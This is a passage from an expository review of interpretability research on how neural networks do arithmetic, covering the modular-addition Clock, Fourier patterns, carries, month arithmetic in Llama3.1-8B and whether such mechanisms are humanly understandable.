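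Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the network copies whatever it attends to.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: runs all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
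| Medium | The network's division into three separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | Also that attention depends almost only on a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The medium proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of brute force, because the three paths let it check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The short proof uses the most understanding of the networks but gives the weakest guarantee. "Attend to the largest and copy it" is nearly true of these networks, but the small deviations lower the short proof's guarantee by 30 percentage points.

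Much of that loss arises because a proof has to cover the worst case, in which the unexplained parts of a network do as much harm as possible. In one step of the attention calculation, several matrices each have a small unexplained remainder. Assuming the worst combination of these remainders gives an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such remainders don't build up.

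Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested their account of the Pizza's neurons. The curve in their integral is never steeper than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can depart from it. From this they proved, without running the network on every pair of inputs, that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% shows that the integral captures part of the computation, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. In the network, crowded rectangles in one place partly make up for gaps nearby, and Yip and colleagues had no way to account for this with little computation.

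This pessimism is a particular problem for mechanisms like the Pizza, whose accuracy depends on errors cancelling. The other obstacle is that each proof has to be written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main barrier to using the method on larger models, and explores building proofs from features that an automatic tool finds.

### Fourier patterns without usable remainders

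Most accounts of arithmetic in language models begin with a Fourier transform that shows a few strong periods, usually 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that this pattern alone does not mean a model has usable information about remainders. They tested for that information by training a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its embedding.

A strong period is necessary for such a probe to work, but not sufficient. The paper's proof places each number at position Ar + Bm on a line, where r is its last digit and m is the number formed by the digits before it, so 27 has r = 7 and m = 2. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at 7, 7.01 and 7.02, and the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1 instead, the numbers 7, 16 and 25 are all at 7, so no probe can tell their last digits apart. The Fourier transform has equally strong peaks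 for period 10 and its fractions in both cases, because their strength depends only on A.

Trained models show the same gap. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe for the last digit scored around 0 on the LSTM and 85 on the transformer, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

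Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text has Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the trained transformer's embeddings still had the peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. So a Fourier peak can come from the statistics of written numbers without any structure that helps with arithmetic.

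Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier patterns. The criticism applies less to these two groups, who also removed frequencies to see what failed, than to claims that rest only on the shape of an embedding. Larger models also do well on the stricter test. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. That result does not cover the circles of period 20, 50 and 100 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama3.1-8B, for which the evidence is still the probes and steering experiments that Feucht and colleagues ran.

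## Whether a clean mechanism works beyond its usual inputs

A mechanism can work beyond its training examples in at least three ways. It can handle new pairs of numbers from those examples, such as 55 + 71 when 55 and 71 appeared only in separate sums. It can handle numbers larger than any in the examples. It can also work on a new task, as when a model that adds numbers uses the same neurons to count forward through the months. Success in one of these ways is weak evidence of success in the others.

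### New pairs, but no new numbers

On new pairs, the modular addition network does about as well as any network could, because the Clock is right for every pair. But the network cannot handle larger numbers, because it has no input or output logit for a 114th number. Its circles also close after exactly 113 steps, so its answers are correct only modulo 113. For 60 + 60 it outputs 7, and it cannot compute the ordinary sum, 120, or the sum modulo 12. To study other moduli, Nanda and colleagues had to train other networks.

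This limit comes from the trained network, which stores the positions of 113 particular numbers and has no rule for producing the next one. The Clock method itself works for any modulus, and anyone who understands it can calculate the sines and cosines for a modulus of 127. Whether "the mechanism" extends to larger numbers therefore depends on whether the term means the general method or the weights that implement it.

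### Column addition and the carry

Column addition works on numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for each column and keeps only the carry from one column to the next. *Rational Transductors* (2026) explains that a column creates a carry if its two digits add up to more than 9, passes on a carry from the right if they add up to exactly 9, and stops it if they add up to less. In 39,999 + 1, the last column creates a carry, the next three pass it on, and the first column stops it by turning 3 into 4.

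Small transformers often fail to learn this rule from short examples. In one experiment in *Rational Transductors*, a two-layer transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits could add 20-digit numbers but got no 100-digit sums right. The paper attributes this failure to the difficulty of tracking a carry over hundreds of steps. A simpler obstacle probably contributed too, because this transformer learned a separate code for each position in the text, and its training never included the later positions. A variant with the same backbone, designed to track a state from one digit to the next, learned the exact rule.

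*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes a similar weakness in binary addition, where standard transformers struggle with longer numbers unless the input contains hints about each digit's position. Training on other tasks can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on a version of addition called reverse addition failed on numbers longer than those in their training examples. Transformers also trained on longer examples of related tasks could add longer numbers, often up to the length of the related examples.

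### Numbers that fit in one token

The detailed accounts of arithmetic in language models mostly avoid this problem because they use numbers that fit in a single token. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the largest such number is 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama3.1-8B.

Even among numbers that are a single token, a description may hold only over a limited range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers below 100, and it also worked for numbers they had left out of the fit. But the main direction in which GPT-J's number representations vary has a sharp break at 100, so they infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

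When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to write it from left to right, but carries move from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that three language models anticipated carries with a shortcut that looked only one digit ahead.

In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the hundreds digits add up to 7 and the tens digits to 9. The units add up to 18, which pushes the tens over 9 and makes the answer 808, but a model that looks only at the tens cannot detect this carry into the hundreds. With two numbers, the carry is uncertain only when the next column adds up to exactly 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be as large as 3, so the carry out of it is uncertain whenever the column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens about three times in ten. The models did fairly well with two numbers, but their accuracy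 fell substantially with more.

A circle or a heuristic neuron for single-token numbers does not explain how a model passes a carry from one token to another.

### Months beyond December

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B on adding as many as two full cycles of months, weekdays or hours. The questions about months show how the model handles larger numbers that still fit in one token. In these questions, the "sum" is the starting month's number plus the number of months to add, before any wrapping.

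| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extended the calendar-month test to all 1,074 questions with sums up to 96. The model was still always right for sums up to 12, but its accuracy over the whole set was only 36.3%, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

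This model gets well over 90% of ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100 right, so the addition is not too hard for it. Many of the errors seem to arise after it has added, since the transplants by Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases where the model had named the wrong month. The other 37% are harder to interpret, since either the addition or the transplant may have failed. When the researchers copied sums the other way, from ordinary additions into months questions, the model converted small sums correctly but failed more often as the sums grew, in a pattern that closely matched its usual mistakes.

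### Training the circles and ignoring the answers

If the model uses circles to add, tidier circles might give better answers. Todd and colleagues tested this with LoRAs, which are small trainable adjustments to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained one LoRA in the ordinary way, on the correct months, and another without any answers, rewarding only the shape of the circles in layer 18.

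They used circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, one set for the starting month and one for the number of months to add. On each circle, they compared the average position of every value v with its ideal position:

loss = (1/n) Σ |observed average for v − ideal position for v|² / r²,

where n is the number of values and r measures how widely the original model's averages spread around their centre. On the circle of period 5, for example, 3 and 8 have the same ideal position. A second term controlled how far individual questions scattered around each average. Both LoRAs trained only on questions with sums up to 24.

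| Training | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 | All sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
| LoRA trained on answers | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| LoRA trained on circles | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| All weights trained on answers | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% | 63.2% |

The overall difference between the two LoRAs is too small to matter, since the result for circles varied by about 4 points between runs. Both figures also come from the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. The advantage of training on circles is more convincing for sums above 36, where it gave better results in 73 of 85 comparisons that used the same layer and LoRA size.

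The training worked best with the right circles and each number at its correct point on them. The same training on randomly chosen planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and assigning the numbers to the wrong points on the right circles lowered it to 10.2%. A perfectly round shape mattered less. When the targets were the model's own uneven average positions, moved further apart, accuracy still rose to 61.9%, which was about two-thirds of the full gain.

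#### Copying the tidy circles

Todd and colleagues then copied the sharpened circles into the original model for each question. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied random directions. Sharpened circles at this point in the model were not enough to improve the answers, even though training the model to produce them had doubled its accuracy.

The improvement was elsewhere in the same layer. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%. These directions mainly represented the sum. When Todd and colleagues replaced each question's activity in these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. Averaging over questions with the same number of added months gave only 22.2%.

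Training had therefore made the circles for the two inputs cleaner, which led the model to form a clearer sum. Copying the input circles in layer 18 probably came too late, because the model combines its inputs there.

A second task gives another reason not to assume that a tidy mechanism performs well. Llama3.1-8B had to continue text whose lines have a fixed maximum width, which requires counting the characters since the last line break. The model represents this count on a helix.

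| Training | Fit to an ideal helix | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 13.5 |
| LoRA trained on answers | 73% | 4.6 |
| LoRA trained on the helix | 93% | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, but the model with the tidiest helix was not the most accurate. Copying the helix from either trained model into the original again reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9. Tidy structure can therefore be a useful training target, but it is not a reliable way to rank models by accuracy.

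#### Where the errors arise

Todd and colleagues found that training a small LoRA on the answers in any one layer up to layer 14 fixed nearly all errors for sums from 25 to 36. Training one in a later layer barely helped. They say this pattern surprised them. It complicates the view that the model adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum, because adjusting the later layers should help most if conversion were the only problem.

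In the experiment with averages, the later layers also did much better once they received a clearer sum, without any training of their own. The original model's sum may often be clear enough to read out as a number but not clear enough for the later layers to turn into a month, which would reconcile the findings. The problem would then lie in how the sum is passed from one step to the next. This remains a conjecture, because no one has yet explained how the model converts 14 into February.

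### One adder for several subjects

Llama3.1-8B does poorly on large sums of months, but its addition mechanism is general across types of sum. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 contribute to sums of months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues also reworded the questions and measured accuracy with and without these neurons, again for sums of up to one cycle.

| Question | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed |
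|---|---|---|
| Months, usual wording | 81.3% | 36.8% |
| Months until a birthday | 50.8% | 34.1% |
| Months until a woman gives birth | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| Hours, usual wording | 93.1% | 50.7% |
| Hours until a flight | 39.5% | 23.0% |
| Hours, with a remark about military time | 86.3% | 48.4% |

Removing the neurons hurt performance under every wording, so the mechanism is not tied to one form of question. But the model's accuracy on months ranged from 19% to 81% depending on the wording. A shared adder is useful only if the rest of the model gives it the right numbers and uses the result correctly.

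The evidence for reuse also covers only counting forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?", and they caution that other models may work differently. There is some reason to doubt that subtraction would use the same neurons. For each digit position, Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 most sensitive neurons per layer when Llama 3 8B adds with the 100 most sensitive when it subtracts. The overlap averaged 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. In the Llama models, the addition mechanism seems to carry over to other subjects much more readily than to other operations.

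### What each side has tested

The evidence from Nikankin and colleagues mainly concerns new pairs of single-token numbers. It is less direct than the evidence from Nanda and colleagues, who knew exactly which pairs their network had trained on. The mistakes that Nikankin and colleagues trace to weak heuristics also involve single-token numbers, so they do not show how the mechanism would handle longer numbers.

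For the trigonometric account, Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence covers a similarly narrow range of numbers, while Feucht and colleagues' evidence concerns new tasks. Reuse of a mechanism on new tasks does not by itself decide between the two accounts, because a rule that favours even results would be as useful for calculating with months as for ordinary sums. Neither side has shown that its mechanism can add numbers of any length, as column addition can.

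## Whether these mechanisms are non-human or only unfamiliar

The Clock is unfamiliar to most people, but some mathematicians consider it close to the obvious method, given the form in which the network receives its numbers.

### The case that the Clock is natural

A one-hot input represents a number by the position of a 1 in a list of p entries, not by the number's size. To add b, the network has to move the 1 along by b places, wrapping round at the end. With p = 5, the list for 2 is [0, 0, 1, 0, 0], and moving the 1 along by four places gives [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], the list for 1.

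Mathematicians have a standard operation that does this, called convolution. Write [t = a] for the entry at place t in the list for a, which is 1 if t equals a and 0 otherwise. The convolution of the lists for a and b is

Σ [t − s = a] × [s = b] = [t = a + b], summed over every place s.

Only s = b can contribute, and it does so only when t is a + b.

The Fourier transform turns any list f(t) into F(k) = Σ f(t)e^(−2πikt/p), summed over t. Here i is the square root of −1, and e^(−iθ) stands for the point with coordinates cos θ and −sin θ. A list with a single 1 becomes a single point on the circle at each frequency k, and

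e^(−2πika/p) × e^(−2πikb/p) = e^(−2πik(a + b)/p),

which is the transform of the list for a + b. Multiplying two such points adds their angles. Written out in sines and cosines, this multiplication is the pair of identities that the Clock uses.

A direct convolution combines entries from many places. After a Fourier transform, each frequency needs only one multiplication and does not affect the others. The Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies every convolution this way, which makes it a natural basis for a network built from matrix multiplications.

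People already use the same idea to multiply very long numbers. The number 10ᵃ is a 1 followed by *a* zeros, so its digits form a one-hot list, and multiplying it by 10ᵇ adds the exponents to give 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ. In general, multiplying two numbers means convolving their digits and then carrying, and a well-known fast method does the convolution with Fourier transforms.

The argument explains the circles better than it explains why the network needs so few of them. An exact convolution uses every frequency and returns a list with a single 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of its 56 frequencies and chose the answer with the highest score.

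### Three replies

One objection is that the argument applies too broadly, since ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is also a convolution and should lead to the Fourier basis too. But for ordinary addition, a network could instead convert each one-hot input back into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. The line between ordinary and modular addition is hard to draw, because addition that never wraps around is the same as modular addition with a large enough modulus.

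Fu and colleagues tested a version of this case by training transformers from random weights on sums up to 999, with each number represented as a single token. The representations varied with the training method and the starting weights, and some networks never learned to add unseen pairs. Probes for remainders did no better than chance. Some networks had strong Fourier peaks, but not at the expected periods.

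When the numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, two training methods both produced clear circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Each output token in this setting is a sum modulo 1000, sometimes with a carry, so wrapping is part of the task. One-hot inputs therefore do not seem to be enough to produce a consistent set of circles. But the experiment does not show that the other networks added sizes, and a network that failed to generalise is little evidence of how a successful one would add.

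A second reply is that an algorithm is easy to call natural once someone has found it. The convolution argument appeared months after the discovery of the Clock. At least one researcher reportedly did arrive at the algorithm independently when asked how they would solve the task if they were a transformer, but this evidence is anecdotal.

Edelman and colleagues link the task to the method more firmly. They studied simple networks without attention, whose neurons square their inputs, and asked which weights give the widest margin for their total size. Training with a slight penalty on large weights tends towards such solutions. They proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every neuron in a widest-margin network has weights that are pure waves of a single frequency, and that the phase of its output wave is the sum of the phases of its two input waves.

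This theory also came after the discovery, but it gives the exact margin that training should approach, and networks with moduli of 23 and 71 did approach it. The theory requires at least one neuron for each frequency. These simple networks meet that requirement, but the transformer uses only five frequencies, so the proof does not predict everything about the Clock.

The third reply is that the Clock is familiar as well as natural, because teachers already explain modular arithmetic with a clock face. The network's extra frequencies are like additional clocks whose hands move at different speeds. The main difference is in the last step, where a person looks at where the hand points, while the network compares the hand's position with every candidate answer.

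### Human precedents for the number circles

Llama's circles for ordinary numbers have a precedent too. Goodfire compares them to a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several moduli. With moduli of 3, 5 and 7, the number 17 is (2, 2, 3) and 26 is (2, 1, 5). Adding each pair of remainders under its own modulus gives (1, 3, 1), which represents 43. Because no carries pass between the remainders, designers of digital circuits have used such systems for fast arithmetic.

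A standard residue number system uses moduli with no common factor, so each remainder adds new information. In Llama, by contrast, a number's position on the circle of period 10 already fixes its positions on the circles of periods 2 and 5. Goodfire suspects the model needs this redundancy because neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on the large circles.

The periods reflect a human convention. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in three number bases and tested which remainders a probe could read from the embeddings.

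| Base | Remainders the probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | After division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | After division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None better than chance |

Fu and colleagues point out that a sum modulo 10 splits into independent sums modulo 2 and modulo 5, and a sum modulo 15 into sums modulo 3 and modulo 5. A sum modulo 16 has no such split, because 16's only prime factor is 2. This may explain the difference, but the last digit in base 16 still shows whether a number is odd or even, so the network could have represented parity.

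The periods also depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. With six-digit numbers in base 10, the usual periods appeared when each token held three digits but not when most numbers were single tokens. The circles therefore depend partly on how people write numbers and how engineers split text into tokens.

Decimal notation does not explain everything, however. Small language models carry almost no readable information about remainders after division by 7 or 9. But in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, the probe scored 84 for division by 7 and 92 for 9, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

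### How the choice of transform changes what people can read

Modular multiplication provides a test of the argument for naturalness. If training favours the transform that makes a task simple, a network that multiplies should use waves that are regular when the numbers are ordered by their exponents, rather than the waves used by a network that adds.

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which equals 1 modulo 7. Direct calculation gives the same answer, since 15 leaves remainder 1 after division by 7. Because 3⁶ equals 1, exponents wrap round at 6. Multiplying these numbers modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding on a clock with six marks, labelled 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 in that order.

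The next table shows one wave that goes once round this clock.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Height of the wave | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The heights jump up and down from left to right. Ordered by exponent, they are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and follow a single cosine.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* applies this reordering to a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The network has the same design as the one Nanda and colleagues trained to add, and it also learned from 30% of the pairs. The table compares the results of applying the two transforms to the same trained weights and neurons.

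| Measure | Transform for addition | Transform for multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's spectrum (0 is even, 1 is most concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Prominent frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

When networks multiply, they use every frequency in the transform for addition, but this does not mean that they multiply in a more complicated way than they add. Someone who had only that transform would still have had good reason to call the mechanism illegible.

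The same pattern appeared with ten different primes, and in about 80% of the training runs with p = 113. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Clock because it consists of patterns in the weights and neurons, without experiments that remove the four frequencies. Before electronic calculators, people also used this method to multiply ordinary numbers, adding their logarithms with printed tables or slide rules.

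### Four senses of "non-human"

People who call a mechanism non-human may mean that nobody works that way, that nobody would design it, that it is hard to learn, or that no one could follow it. The table applies each sense to the Clock and to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

| Sense | The Clock | A bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| People do not work this way | Mostly true: people may turn one hand, but not five at once | Partly true: people check size and last digits, but not with thousands of rules |
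| People would not design it | False for someone who knows about convolution | True: nobody would write thousands of overlapping rules to add two numbers |
| It is hard to learn | It takes school trigonometry | Each rule is easy, but the whole collection is hard |
| No one could follow it | False | True for a person working by hand, but no one has shown it to be impossible in principle |

Even the first row is less certain than it looks, because it compares a network's mechanism with what people say they do. Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people may reach decisions by one process and explain them by another.

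Lipton's definition of simulatability also makes the last row more exact. He calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction, from the model's inputs and weights, in a reasonable time. Simulatability can depend on the size of the model or on the amount of calculation per prediction, and these can differ greatly. For example, a decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows a single path. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton argues that, given human limits, people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

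By this standard, even the small modular addition network is not simulatable. Its MLP and output matrices alone need about 145,000 multiplications per answer, which would take 40 hours at one a second. The Clock formula that explains the network is simulatable, because scoring all 113 candidates takes 565 cosines, which someone with a calculator could finish in an afternoon.

Lipton distinguishes this from decomposability, which requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. The bag of heuristics does well by that standard, since each rule is easy to describe. But it contains thousands of neurons, and Lipton warns that a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The bag of heuristics is therefore the harder of the two mechanisms to follow as a whole, even though its parts are more familiar.

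### Teaching machine concepts to people

The Clock is easy to teach partly because mathematicians already had terms for it. Chess is a harder test, since programs have played better than any human for decades. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

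Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For each concept, they looked for a direction with few nonzero entries along which activity was higher in the continuation AlphaZero chose than in worse ones. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, which did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

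Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
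| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, to look for moves that seem wrong at first.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the opposing king and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players usually consider a bad trade. In another puzzle for the same concept, it quietly repositions its queen and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. One grandmaster improved from zero to two correct out of four on this concept, and called one of the ideas "not natural". But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in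 common. These players may have learned to find some of the moves without being able to state the idea behind them, whereas a person who learns the Clock can state the rule and predict its answers.

#### New words for unfamiliar ideas

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts. A familiar label encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. For example, a neuron that responds to positive reviews may not track what people mean by "sentiment".

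Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. In one experiment, Google's model Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for the high-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused. Its lowest-scoring answers were often refusals, so the word captured something about how Gemma scored answers, although the difference in average scores was modest.

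In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. They asked the model, Gemma, to describe each word, then replaced the word in the prompt with that description. On average, the new words moved the answers 92% of the way from Gemma's usual behaviour to the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83%. Plain English therefore captured most of the effect, but all seven properties were already human concepts.

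When Gemma was asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people do not use it to mean "brief". But people can easily learn this meaning, so it is unfamiliar without being hard to understand.

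### Whether some mechanisms will stay out of reach

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. Machines had more and more in common with people while they were catching up, but a machine that surpasses people must do something that people do not yet know how to do. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. They wrote in 2025 that the general concept behind the move was still not understood.

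But better performance does not always require unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that it can also come from more computing power or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better at arithmetic than any person, and engineers understand completely how it works.

The strongest argument that some mechanisms will stay beyond human understanding rests more on their length than on their strangeness. People can understand the Clock because one short formula captures the structure of modular addition. Judging a chess position or recognising a face may have no comparable structure. If the shortest accurate description of a mechanism contained millions of conditions, a person might easily understand each one but could not hold enough of them in mind to predict what the mechanism would do. New words and better mathematics would help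 only if they shortened the description.

Some evidence from chess supports this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play.

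By contrast, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activity, although the network was trained without human games. A search that did not start from human concepts also found several patterns that people could interpret. This suggests that some human ideas about chess come from the game itself and that a machine can rediscover them.

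Neither result shows how much of a network people could eventually understand. When human concepts fade in the deeper layers, those layers may be computing something beyond human understanding, or something that people could explain with the right tools. Modular multiplication looked like noise until researchers analyzed it with a different transform. The AlphaZero teaching experiment doesn't show what people can't learn either, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts for being teachable and taught them to four of the best players in the world. The directions they rejected may have been too hard to teach or may have been meaningless.

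Researchers have also failed to explain some small networks, including about half of those that Wu and colleagues trained on rearrangements of five objects, and Charton's base-1000 network for common divisors. Failing to find a short explanation does not show that none exists. Showing that is much harder, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object.
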